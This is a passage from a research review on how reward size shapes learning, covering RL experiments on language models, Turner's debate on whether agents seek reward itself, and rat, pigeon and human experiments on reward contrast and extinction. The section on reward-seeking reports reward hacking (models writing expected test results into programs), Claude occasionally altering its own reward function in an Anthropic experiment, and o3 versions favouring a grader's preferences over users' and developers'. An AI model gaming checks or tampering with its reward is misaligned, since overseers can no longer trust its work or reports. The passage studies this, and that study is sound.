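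The model's proponents acknowledge that it may leave out too much of an agent's training history. For example, an agent penalised early for a crude form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would have earned more. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes selection on measurable traits more exactly.

Experiments on small language models give some support to the idea that training reinforces general ways of acting. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but if it fails twice, it is better to try a hammer. There were nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and tools. The researchers then gave the models a reward of 1 for each puzzle solved, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of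 the rewards.

When the models rarely switched tools to begin with, the results were close to all or nothing. Out of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the nine rules in 138, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. The rewards had evidently strengthened a general skill of switching after failure. This fits Turner's account better than one in which reward attaches a value to each action separately.

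The total reward a behaviour earned did not determine whether the model learned it. Over 102,400 attempts, runs with groups of 4 and runs with groups of 256 discovered the switch about equally often. But training succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with the small groups and only 1 of 10 with the large ones. The model learns to switch from any group in which at least one attempt switches and wins, and a second winner in the same group adds little. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with a winner. The chance of success was 50% at about 35 such groups and 90% at about 80.

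When the switch was too rare, training made it even rarer, because the key usually worked and kept earning reward. The learning rate changed how many successful groups a run needed, but the outcome still depended on those groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not vary the size of the reward. With plain gradient steps, a larger reward would act like a higher learning rate, though some optimizers cancel part of the difference. A larger reward might reduce the number of successes needed, but it could not reduce that number to zero.

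### Whether a weaker signal changes the outcome

If reward size only sets the speed of learning, a weaker signal should produce the same result more slowly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this prediction by making the reward unreliable. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, and randomly flipped some results of the check for whether a program was correct. The key quantity in their theory is J, the share of correct programs that earn the reward minus the share of incorrect ones that do.

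On average, a correct program earns J more than an incorrect one. For a plain policy gradient, the average update would therefore be J times what it would be with a perfect checker, just as if every reward had been multiplied by J. GRPO complicates this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In the simplest version of the theory, the probability p of writing an incorrect program changes at the rate

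$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If J is positive, p falls towards zero, whether J is 0.1 or 1. If J is zero, p does not change systematically, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. When there are several correct approaches, the theory also predicts that the one most likely at the start will prevail.

The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before this training. The table shows its results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

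| Correct programs rewarded | Incorrect programs rewarded | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. A slight bias towards rewarding incorrect programs almost destroyed the model's ability, while a checker that missed 70% of correct programs still produced an improvement. The results also show different learning speeds, but they give less support to the claim that all positive values of J lead to the same final accuracy, because the curves were still rising when training stopped.

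The two rows with a J of 0.3 also show that the average gap between rewards isn't enough to predict the speed. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 when the checker misses correct programs and 0.68 when it accepts incorrect ones, which matches the order of the results. But J/σ is a rough guide to speed at best, because it is about 1.54 for the checker with a J of 0.7, which did clearly better than either of the other two.

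The prediction of a shared endpoint also depends on leaving out the KL penalty, as Rad and colleagues did in their experiments. With the penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the reference model. A smaller J weakens the reward's pull, so the model learns more slowly and also ends up closer to where it started, however long training continues.

### Whether agents come to pursue reward itself

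Turner also makes the more disputed claim that trained agents will not, in general, care mainly about reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them when it succeeded. Training does select agents that get high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so this selection alone doesn't show that agents will care about reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but most people don't make it their main aim.

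Critics reply that the argument covers only a narrow class of agents, those trained with model-free algorithms, which adjust a policy directly. Model-based agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions and can search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so reward is their target by design. The critics argue that people and large language models also optimise for reward, and cite reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in how their work is scored. In a note added in 2023, Turner said that the essay addresses model-free policy gradients, including PPO, although in the essay itself he expected its main lessons to apply more widely.

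In a later reply, Turner distinguished two behaviours that people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected test results into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not value the reward signal itself. Tampering with that signal would be better evidence that it does. Turner points to an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude altered it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

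Turner also gave up one of the original arguments, which assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after acquiring other goals. Language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, and their training text may include claims that clever AI systems pursue it. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reward-seeking from the start. Turner now considers this outcome more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

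A toy model suggests when reward-seeking might spread. On each task, the agent either reasons about what will earn reward, with probability q, or relies on habits specific to that task. The logit of q rises at a rate proportional to q(1 − q) times the difference in average reward between the two approaches. If q starts very low, the habits may improve and close the gap before reward-seeking can grow. But if reward-seeking carries over from one task to another and the habits don't, training on a wider variety of tasks favours reward-seeking. Multiplying every reward by the same number would speed up the growth of reward-seeking and the improvement of the habits equally, so in this model the overall scale of rewards doesn't affect whether reward-seeking spreads.

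*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a large model. It examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions favoured the grader's preferences more. This supports the critics' view that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whatever it believes will be rewarded. It does not show that o3 meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since following a grader's preferences about how to do a task is different from preferring reward to doing the task at all.

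The two kinds of agent would respond differently to reward size. When the agent that learned to fetch pellets and juice in separate mazes has to choose between them, it will choose juice if it pursues reward and knows what each one earns. It would make the same choice if both rewards were ten times larger. If it has only the tendencies that past reinforcement built up, its choice will depend on how strong each has become. It might well choose the pellet if it had fetched pellets thousands of times and juice only a few times.

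## The view that reward size counts only relative to expectation

The third view holds that a reward affects a learner only through the gap between what arrives and what the learner expected.

Psychologists often express the idea with a rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here V is the reward the learner expects, r is the reward it gets, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.3 and a rat that initially expects nothing finds juice worth 6 on every visit to a maze. It expects 1.8 after the first visit, 3.1 after the second and 5.3 after the sixth. The gap in brackets, called the prediction error, shrinks towards zero, so the rat learns less from each visit.

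This rat learns only from surprises, but it still ends up storing the reward's full size. It would come to expect 3 from a maze with pellets and 6 from a maze with juice, and given the choice it would take the juice. For size to count only relative to expectation, the stored values would have to be relative too. The rat would then remember juice as the best thing in one maze and pellets as the best thing in the other, and would have no reason to prefer either. Contrast experiments on animals mostly concern how behaviour responds to a change in reward, while experiments on people have tested more directly whether stored values are relative.

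### Choosing between two rewards and working for one

Animals are sensitive to the size of rewards when they choose between two of them. In *Concurrent performances* (Catania, 1963), pigeons pecked keys on variable-interval schedules, which make food available after unpredictable waits and deliver it at the next peck. With two keys, each on its own schedule, the rate of pecking on each key was directly proportional to how long its food lasted. With only one key, changing the duration from 3 to 6 seconds made no difference to how fast the birds pecked.

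The two-key result is an instance of the matching law, according to which animals divide their responses between two options in proportion to what each one yields. A more general version allows for imperfect matching:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = b\left(\frac{M_1}{M_2}\right)^{s}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses, M₁ and M₂ are the sizes of the rewards, b is any bias towards one side, and s is the animal's sensitivity to size. Exact matching means s is 1. If s is 0.5, doubling one reward multiplies the response ratio by only about 1.4. Estimates of sensitivity depend on which responses researchers count. In an experiment that varied how often food arrived in the arms of a maze, the same rats' estimated sensitivity was highest when measured by nose pokes and lowest when measured by entries into each arm.

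Catania's one-key result is not unusual. A 1988 review by Bonem and Crossman found that reward size had inconsistent effects on response rates. One likely reason is that a pigeon on a variable-interval schedule gains hardly any extra food by pecking faster, so its pecking rate depends little on how much it values the food. With a second key, each peck at one key is made instead of a peck at the other. The flat response rate on one key is therefore poor evidence that pigeons value 3 and 6 seconds of food equally, just as a perfect score in CoinRun was poor evidence about whether the agent valued the coin.

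### Crespi's runway

In 1928 Elliott gave rats bran mash at the end of a maze and then switched them to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. According to *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, the rats slowed down and entered more blind alleys after the switch. They ran more slowly than rats that had received seeds all along.

Leo Crespi's better-known experiment of 1942 changed the amount of food. According to a reference article from EBSCO, three groups of rats ran down a straight runway to 256 pellets (about a full day's ration), 16 pellets or a single pellet. Rats given more food ran faster, and after 20 trials the 256-pellet group was running at slightly over a metre per second. Crespi then gave all three groups 16 pellets. The rats that had been getting 256 slowed down and ran slower than those that had always had 16, while the rats that had been getting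 one pellet came to run faster than those that had always had 16.

Crespi called these results the depression effect and the elation effect. Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962), in *The Crespi Effect*, define both as changes in performance greater than one would predict from the new level of reward. In 1949 Zeaman, who measured how long rats took to respond, suggested calling them negative and positive contrast, and these names have lasted.

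A learner that only updated its expectations would not show negative contrast. Suppose a rat's running speed follows its expected reward, and its expectation starts at 256 pellets and moves 30% of the way to 16 on every trial. The expectation would fall to 184, 134 and then 98, and would still be 44 after six trials. The rat's speed would fall toward that of rats that always had 16 pellets, but never below it. Yet Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, notes that the difference between the groups in Crespi's experiment peaked around four to six trials after the drop, when this rat would still expect more than 16 pellets.

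Daniel accepts a result as negative contrast only if two simpler explanations fail. The first is that the animal responds only to the current reward and adjusts at once. The second is that each reward strengthens the response a little and each disappointment weakens it a little, so the animal adjusts slowly. Under either explanation, an animal switched from a large reward to a small one would do no worse than an animal that had only ever received the small one.

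Other experiments support the idea that the drop has to violate an expectation. When Gonzalez, Gleitman and Bitterman reduced a large reward in small steps in 1962, rats slowed down gradually and showed no contrast. Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, reports that a rat's reaction depends on the ratio of the new reward to the old one, not on their absolute sizes. A drop from 32% to 4% sugar should therefore disturb a rat about as much as a drop from 16% to 2%. If this held everywhere, multiplying every reward by the same number would leave contrast unchanged.

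But Crespi's results before the shift are difficult for the strict form of the view. After 20 trials, the rats had had plenty of opportunity to learn how much food to expect. If only the gap between reward and expectation mattered, the three groups should have been converging on the same speed, but the rats given more food ran faster. Contrast is also short-lived. In the standard version of the experiment, in which rats drink sugar water, Daniel puts recovery from the earlier large reward at three to five days, after which the animals settle at a level that fits what they are now getting.

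### Which contrast effects held up

Roberts and Pixley, in *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect*, rank negative contrast among the most reliable phenomena in rat psychology. Positive contrast has been harder to reproduce. The learning theorist Kenneth Spence argued in 1956 that Crespi's and Zeaman's rats had not reached their top speed before the reward was increased, so some of their later acceleration may have come from further practice. It is also hard to test whether positive contrast exists but goes undetected, because a rat already running near its top speed has little room to speed up.

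By the early 1980s, researchers had found conditions that produced positive contrast more reliably, including a long runway and a constant delay before the food. In one experiment, rats made 60 runs before the reward went up, whereas Crespi's rats had made 20 by the point where their speeds are quoted above. Positive contrast still appeared in every group that had not received a sedative. Spence's objection therefore weakens Crespi's evidence for positive contrast but does not explain all the later evidence.

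Even negative contrast has an exception in rats, which usually show it when they run for food pellets but not when they run for sugar water. In 1976, Flaherty and Caprio measured both running and drinking in the same rats. After the sugar water became weaker, these rats licked less of it than rats that had only ever had the weak solution, but they did not run more slowly. Papini calls this one of the most puzzling results in the field and suggests that rats may find it hard to anticipate exactly how sweet a solution will be. Damage to the hippocampus abolishes contrast in running but not in drinking, so the two kinds of contrast also depend on different parts of the brain.

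Many other mammals react badly to a reduced reward. In 1928 Tinklepaugh put a piece of banana under a cup while monkeys watched, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkeys normally ate lettuce, but now they often refused it and became aggressive towards the experimenter. Dogs that were switched from dried liver to ordinary dog pellets rejected the pellets more often than dogs that had only had pellets. Babies who could kick to move a mobile cried more when the number of pieces on it fell from ten to two.

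Goldfish, pigeons and toads generally adjust to a smaller reward without overshooting. Papini trained pigeons to peck a key for either 15 food pellets or one, with a single trial per day. The birds learned faster for 15 pellets, so they could tell the amounts apart. When the reward dropped from 15 to one, their pecking slowed to match the new amount but did not become slower than that of pigeons that had always received one. Toads showed the same pattern when their reward, time in a bowl of water, fell from 1,280 seconds to 80.

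Bitterman proposed in 1975 that contrast and several related effects share one learning mechanism that evolved in the ancestors of mammals and is missing in other vertebrates. The evidence from birds only partly fits this proposal. Starlings that were switched from mealworms to turkey crumbs ate less than starlings that had always had crumbs, which meets the usual definition of contrast. Pigeons show one of the related effects but not others. Papini concludes that no single theory of learning accounts for all the species differences.

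Mice are also a problem for Bitterman's proposal. Daniel gave 64 mice sugar solutions of 32%, 16%, 4% or 2% for ten days, then switched the mice on the two stronger solutions to 4% or 2% for ten more. The groups differed significantly on only two of the later days, when the mice switched to a weaker solution drank more than the others. This resembles a learned response weakening slowly. However, the mice had drunk similar amounts of all four solutions before the change, so a sweeter drink may not have been a much larger reward to them.

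In rats, at least part of the effect seems to be emotional. A sudden reduction in reward releases stress hormones and makes rats less sensitive to pain, and Papini cites many studies in which anti-anxiety drugs reduced contrast. But Roberts and Pixley gave rats the tranquilliser chlorpromazine and still found negative contrast in their running. Amsel's frustration theory offers an explanation for the emotional evidence. According to the theory, an unexpectedly poor reward produces an unpleasant state, which the animal learns to associate with the places and cues that came before it. This would explain why a rat runs more slowly than its present food warrants, and why it recovers once it stops expecting more.

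### Motivation or habit

Crespi's results forced a change in Clark Hull's learning theory, the most influential of the time. In 1943 Hull had treated reward size as one influence on habit strength, the tendency to respond that training builds up. Habit strength grows over many trials, so it should not collapse in a few. If 256 pellets had given rats a stronger habit of running, they should have kept outrunning the others for some time after the food was reduced, but they were soon running more slowly than the others.

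Hull therefore moved reward size out of habit strength and into a separate quantity called incentive. UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, gives the revised formula as

$$E = D \times H \times K - I$$

E is the strength of the tendency to respond at a given moment, D is drive, such as hunger, H is habit strength, K is incentive and I is inhibition. In this version, H depends mainly on how many times the animal has been rewarded for the response. Suppose two rats have made the same number of runs, and each has a habit strength of 0.8, a drive of 1 and no inhibition. With an incentive of 1 for a large meal and 0.5 for a small one, their tendencies to run are 0.8 and 0.4. If the first rat's meal shrinks, its incentive can drop to 0.5 within a few trials, which halves its tendency to run even though its habit strength has not changed. The formula explains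 the speed of this change but not why rats overshoot, which the idea of frustration is meant to explain.

Spence went further and made habit strength depend on practice alone, so that reward affected only motivation. He also added drive and incentive instead of multiplying them, which allows an animal that is not hungry to run for something it likes. Both theorists traced incentive to learned anticipation. A rat that has eaten at the end of a runway starts making small preparatory eating responses on the way there, which they thought energised its running. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, gives the modern conclusion that a reward's motivating effect depends on what the animal has learned to expect.

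*Magnitude of reward in selective learning* contrasts two hypotheses about how a bigger meal produces more anticipation. On Spence's "vigor" hypothesis, a larger reward makes the animal eat more vigorously, so its anticipation is stronger and its final running speed is higher. On the "habit" hypothesis, anticipation depends on how much practice the animal has had at eating. A rat with large meals gets more practice on each trial and speeds up sooner, but a rat with small meals should eventually catch up. Most experiments seemed to favour the vigor hypothesis, but none had continued long enough to be sure that the rats had reached their final speed. The same uncertainty affects experiments on artificial agents that stop after a fixed number of updates.

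One result suggests that large rewards have an effect that lasts even after running speed has returned to normal. In *Reward magnitude shifts*, rats that had been getting large rewards were switched to small ones. Rats shifted this way come to run no faster than rats trained only on small rewards. But when large rewards came in the final stage of training, the rats that had received them before sped up more quickly. Early theorists treated how quickly a response came back as a sign of how well it had been learned, so by their measure the large rewards had a lasting effect. The faster return to top speed could reflect either a stronger habit or a memory that the runway once held more food.

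The evidence from rats counts against the idea that larger rewards simply build stronger habits, but it is less clear how far this applies to artificial agents. An agent trained by a plain policy gradient has no separate quantity like K that affects its choice of action. Everything it has learned is in its parameters, so a smaller reward can change its behavior only through further updates to them. In this respect it is less like a rat than like a goldfish or a toad, which adjust gradually as rewards strengthen or weaken a response. An agent that predicts the outcomes of its actions and chooses between them could adjust much faster. So could a language model whose instructions include the fact that a task now earns a smaller reward.

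### Dopamine responses that adapt

Contrast shows that animals compare rewards, but not whether the comparison affects the signal they learn from. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to carry such a signal. They fire more than usual when a reward is better than predicted, about as usual when it matches the prediction, and less when it is worse. Their firing rate thus changes much like the term r − V in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

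In 2005 Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz tested whether these neurons respond to the absolute size of the difference. They showed monkeys pictures, each signalling that one of two volumes of liquid would follow with equal probability. The same medium volume raised the neurons' firing when it was the larger of the two and lowered it when it was the smaller, which follows from subtracting the expected reward. More surprisingly, the larger volume produced about the same response whether the two volumes were close together or far apart. The neurons had adjusted their sensitivity to the spread of the possible rewards.

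Suppose one picture signals a reward of either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and another signals either 0 or 20. The expected rewards are 1 and 10, so the better outcome exceeds expectation by 1 for the first picture and by 10 for the second. The standard deviations are also 1 and 10, so dividing by them makes both prediction errors 1. Advantage normalization does the same calculation on an artificial agent's rewards. This scaling helps animals because a neuron's firing rate is limited. If a neuron used one fixed scale for every reward, it would either respond almost identically to different small rewards or reach its limit with large ones.

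An animal that learned only from this signal would have no record that one picture had offered ten times as much as the other. Monkeys and people can tell large rewards from small ones, so the brain must keep some information about absolute size. A choice experiment can measure how much of that information remains in the values that people learn.

### Preferences carried out of a poor context

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) taught 60 people the values of unfamiliar symbols and then had them choose between symbols they had never seen together. The rat that found pellets in some mazes and juice in others would need the same test.

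The symbols came in four fixed pairs. In the first pair, each symbol could win €1 or nothing, and in the second, 10 cents or nothing. In the third pair, each symbol could lose €1 or nothing, and in the fourth, 10 cents or nothing. The better symbol in each pair gave the better outcome 75% of the time, and the worse one gave it 25% of the time. Each pair appeared 20 times in a session, mixed in with the others, and people completed two sessions with different symbols in each. Twenty participants saw only the result of the symbol they picked. The other 40 also saw, in half the trials, what the other symbol would have given.

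People learned to choose the better symbol in all four pairs. They chose it slightly more often when €1 was at stake than when 10 cents was, by 10 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. They did equally well at winning money and at avoiding losses.

Afterwards, the researchers showed people every possible pair of the eight symbols from the last session, four times each, and asked which symbol had the higher value. People didn't know the test was coming and got no feedback during it. On average, the better 10-cent symbol had paid 7.5 cents and the worse €1 symbol had paid 25 cents. Yet people chose the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the comparisons that included it, and the €1 symbol in only 41%. They also chose the better symbol from the 10-cent losing pair more often than the worse symbol from the 10-cent winning pair, although the first lost money on average and the second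 made money. These reversals also appeared when the symbols were compared directly with each other.

To explain the choices, Bavard and colleagues compared several learning models. The absolute model is an ordinary Q-learner that records outcomes in euros. The relative model first converts each outcome to a common scale:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R}{|V|} + \max\!\left(0, \frac{-V}{|V|}\right)$$

V is the first outcome other than zero that a person meets in that pair. In the winning pairs, the formula turns a win into 1 and nothing into 0, whether the win is €1 or 10 cents. In the losing pairs, it turns a loss into 0 and escaping a loss into 1. The hybrid model mixes the two records:

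$$R_{\text{hyb}} = \omega R_{\text{rel}} + (1-\omega) R_{\text{abs}}$$

The weight ω is 0 for someone who learns only absolute values and 1 for someone who learns only relative ones. The best-fitting weight averaged about 0.5. The table shows the long-run value of each of the eight symbols under each model, with a weight of 0.5 for the hybrid.

| Symbol | Average payoff | Relative value | Hybrid value |
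|---|---|---|---|
| Win €1, better | +75 cents | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Win €1, worse | +25 cents | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Win 10 cents, better | +7.5 cents | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Win 10 cents, worse | +2.5 cents | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Lose 10 cents, better | −2.5 cents | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Lose 10 cents, worse | −7.5 cents | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Lose €1, better | −25 cents | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lose €1, worse | −75 cents | 0.25 | −0.25 |

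The hybrid column reproduces both reversals and, unlike the relative column, keeps the best €1 symbol well ahead of the best 10-cent symbol. The hybrid model predicts that people will prefer the better 10-cent symbol to the worse €1 symbol when ω exceeds about 0.26, the point at which the two values are equal. In the final test, ω averaged 0.34 among people who saw only the results of their own choices and 0.58 in the group that sometimes also saw the result of the symbol they hadn't chosen.

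Two other models explained only some of the results. One kept absolute values and rescaled them only at the moment of choice. It could explain why people did almost as well with 10 cents as with €1, but not the reversals, because its stored values were still in the right order. In the other, €1 felt less than ten times as good as 10 cents. This model predicted choices during learning as well as the hybrid did, so data from that phase alone could not have distinguished the two. But it could not explain why people preferred a symbol that lost money to one that made money.

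Relative values took time to develop. The absolute model predicted choices better in the first 40 trials of a session, and the relative model did better in the last 40. People who realised that the symbols came in fixed pairs tended to have higher weights on relative value. People with higher weights tended to choose better in the 10-cent pairs but worse in the final test, where they had to judge symbols outside their original pairs.

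People may also have kept picking the better symbol in each pair partly out of habit, a simpler influence that none of these models includes. By the end of training, they had picked it much more often than the worse one. The final test also came immediately after training and involved no money, so it cannot show how long the preferences would last.

Bavard and colleagues compare their relative model to a policy-gradient algorithm, since both learn which option is better in a given situation without learning how much it is worth. By analogy, an agent trained with separate baselines in the pellet maze and the juice maze might develop equally strong tendencies towards pellets and juice. It would have learned to choose the best option in each maze, but not that the reward for juice was twice as large.

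### The form of the adjustment

The 2018 experiment had only two possible outcomes in each pair, so several ways of rescaling them would have given the same results. Later work by Bavard and Palminteri separated them. One candidate is range adaptation, which places each outcome between the worst and the best that its context offers:

$$R_{\text{range}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

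Another model is divisive normalization, an idea from research on perception, which divides the value of an option by the total value of all the options present. With outcomes of 0, 3 and 6, range adaptation gives the 6 a value of 1, and divisive normalization gives it 6/9, or 0.67. Adding a second outcome of 3 would leave the value under range adaptation at 1 and lower the value under divisive normalization to 0.5.

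In 2023 Bavard and Palminteri varied both the number of options in each context and the range of their values. People's choices contradicted divisive normalization and supported range adaptation, except that people gave a mid-range option a value closer to the worst option's than to the best option's.

Under range adaptation, many of the changes a designer might make to rewards would not affect the values an agent learns. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding 100 to each one, cancels out of the formula. So does multiplying the rewards in only one context, which would change the behaviour of an agent with absolute values. The relative size of rewards still matters within a context that has at least three outcomes. If a maze offers juice worth 6, pellets worth 3 and an empty corner, raising the juice to 12 lowers the pellets' learned value from 0.5 to 0.25.

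People adapt only partly, and how much depends on the task. In 2021 Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri made learning easier for some participants, for example by presenting one pair of options at a time instead of mixing the pairs together. These participants adapted more strongly to the range of each pair and made more mistakes when the options appeared in new combinations.

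## The view that smaller rewards can leave stronger attachments

People in Bavard and colleagues' experiment preferred a symbol that had earned them little because it was the better of its pair. The fourth view goes further and holds that a small reward can leave a stronger attachment than a large reward for the same behaviour. The evidence comes mainly from rats that give up sooner after large meals, and from people who seem to like a task more when they have less reason to say they like it.

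### Stopping sooner after larger meals

In 1958 Hulse trained rats to run down a runway for either 1 gram or 0.08 grams of food. Some rats found food on every run and others on just under half of their runs. When Hulse stopped the food, rats that had always found the large meal gave up sooner than rats that had always found the small one. But among the rats fed only sometimes, those used to the large meal kept running for longer. Armus replicated the result for constant rewards in 1959. McCain (1970) notes in *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses* that Wagner's 1961 experiment, which trained rats for 16 or 60 runs, confirmed that larger rewards increase persistence when they come at random on only some runs.

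The result for constant rewards is hard to explain with a simple learning rule. Suppose one rat expects 6 units of food and another expects 3, and each run without food lowers a rat's expectation by 30%. After five such runs, the first rat still expects about 1.0 unit and the second about 0.5. Both expectations fall in the same proportion, so the rat used to more food should always run more eagerly.

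The effect also depends on how long training lasts. McCain gave 24 rats a pellet of either 500 or 45 milligrams on every run. The rats with the larger pellet ran faster over the first four days, but by the end of 54 runs the two groups ran at nearly the same speed. Other experiments in the same laboratory indicated that differences in extinction also fade after 100 or more rewarded runs. McCain found no difference in extinction after long training in 44 rats that found food on half their runs, but warned against relying on a single study.

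Animals other than rats often show the opposite pattern, persisting longer after larger rewards. Papini describes an experiment in which pigeons ran down a runway once a day for either 5 grams or 1 gram of grain. The 5-gram birds kept running longer after the food stopped. Male quail that had run to a box containing eight females also persisted longer than males that had run to a box containing one. Conrad, Guarino and Papini (2020), in *Surprising nonreward and response effort*, compared rats and pigeons on a schedule that required more and more responses per reward, and describe the same difference between the species.

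Even in rats, the result depends on the behaviour. In *Extinction of Consummatory Behavior in Rats*, Mustaca, Freidin and Papini (2002) let rats drink 2% or 32% sugar water in twenty short sessions, then gave them an empty spout. Rats used to the weaker solution lost interest in the spout sooner. *Reinforcement history and the extinction of conditioned salivary response* reports a similar result in dogs, which salivated more after the food stopped if they had learned to expect larger amounts. A general rule that large rewards leave weak traces therefore can't explain why rats abandon a runway early.

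### Frustration and occasional reward

Amsel's frustration theory, which also offers an explanation of contrast, accounts for the runway results. The more food a rat expects, the more an empty goal box frustrates it, and after a few empty runs the runway alone makes it hesitate or turn back. A rat used to 1 gram of food therefore stops running sooner than a rat used to 0.08 grams. Papini also lists the finding that rats can give up sooner after more training, which fits the theory because more training builds a firmer expectation of food.

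According to the theory, rats that find food on only some runs get frustrated during training. They set off half expecting an empty box, and on some of those runs they find food. Frustration becomes one of the cues for running, so it no longer stops them when the food disappears for good. Missing a large reward frustrates a rat more than missing a small one, which gives it more practice at running while frustrated. The theory thus explains why larger occasional rewards made Hulse's and Wagner's rats more persistent.

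The usual test for frustration uses two runways in a row, with a goal box at the end of each. Bower, in *The Influence of Graded Reductions in Reward and Prior Frustrating Events*, traces the design to Amsel and Roussel in 1952. They trained rats to expect food in the first box, then left it empty on half the runs. The rats ran faster down the second runway when the first box had been empty than when it had held food. Wagner later found that rats that had never had food in the first box did not show the same burst of speed, so the missing food seems to have had an effect of its own, apart from any slowing caused by eating.

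*Resistance to Extinction*, a chapter from a university course, compares frustration with two other explanations. According to discrimination theory, animals persist because it is hard to notice that the reward has stopped. A single empty box is a clear sign of change to a rat that has found food on every run, but a rat fed at random on half its runs would find five empty boxes in a row about 3% of the time by chance. According to Capaldi's sequential hypothesis, a rat that is rewarded occasionally often remembers an empty box when it sets off on a run that ends in food, so it learns to run when it has that memory.

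Behavior trained with occasional reward outlasts behavior trained with constant reward because it is harder to notice when occasional rewards have stopped. This doesn't explain Hulse's result for meal size. If a meal comes every time, its absence is just as informative whether the meal was 0.08 grams or 1 gram, unless the bigger meal was also a more noticeable part of the surroundings.

McCuller, Wong and Amsel, in *Transfer of persistence from fixed-ratio barpress training to runway extinction*, found evidence that failing to notice the end of rewards does not fully explain persistence. They trained rats to press a bar 100 times for each reward, and these rats later persisted longer in a runway after its food had stopped than a comparison group did. In a second experiment, rats that had needed more presses per reward persisted longer in the runway. Pressing a bar should not have made it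 harder to notice that the runway's food had stopped, so the rats seem to have learned to keep going without reward and carried this into a different task.

The persistence that follows occasional reward is hard to explain with any theory in which each reward strengthens a response and each omission weakens it. In *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) still treat it as a challenge to accounts that tie the likelihood of responding to the strength of what the animal has learned. None of the three explanations above requires the rat to like the runway more because it was rewarded less there.

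### Insufficient reward

In their 1962 book *Deterrents and Reinforcement*, Lawrence and Festinger applied Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to rats. The theory holds that people feel uncomfortable when they know they are doing something without good reason, and that one way to ease the discomfort is to find more to like in it. Lawrence and Festinger argued that a rat that keeps running for too little food, or after long delays, similarly develops something close to liking, an extra attraction to the place or the activity that keeps it running when the food stops.

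Their experiments fitted the theory. The number of unrewarded runs during training predicted persistence better than the proportion of unrewarded runs did, and rats that had climbed a steeper slope for food kept running for longer after the food stopped. But these experiments mostly measured persistence, which could also come from learning to run while frustrated. McCuller and colleagues' result also fits the theory less well, because an extra attraction to a bar would not make a rat run down a runway, though an extra attraction to the food might.

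Choice between the two sources is a better test of attraction, and it favours constant reward. In work by D'Amato and colleagues from 1958 and several later experiments, animals responded more to a signal for constant reward than to one for occasional reward (cited in Nevin and Grace, 2000, *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*). Yet in many procedures animals stop responding sooner after constant reward. They can therefore prefer the constant source but persist longer at the occasional one.

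### Food met when hungry

Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, taught twelve wild-caught starlings to get food by pecking two coloured keys. In separate sessions, each bird used one key when it was hungry and the other after it had been eating. The birds earned the same food equally often from both keys. When offered the two keys together, they preferred the one they had used when hungrier.

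Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, report that starlings preferred the key associated with hunger regardless of how hungry the birds were at the test. The preference therefore can't be explained just by hungry birds being drawn to whatever they had met when hungry. They also found that starlings could prefer this key even when its food took longer to arrive.

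This resembles the test with pellets and juice in separate mazes, because training never rewarded the birds for choosing between the keys. It is good evidence that two rewards of the same physical size can differ lastingly in value, but it only indirectly supports the idea that small rewards leave stronger attachments. A morsel benefits a bird more when it is hungry than when it is full. If the morsel is worth 5 to the bird when hungry and 2 when full, and the bird remembers those values, it should later choose the key whose food was worth 5. The larger reward, measured by benefit to the bird, therefore left the stronger preference.

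### Paying people

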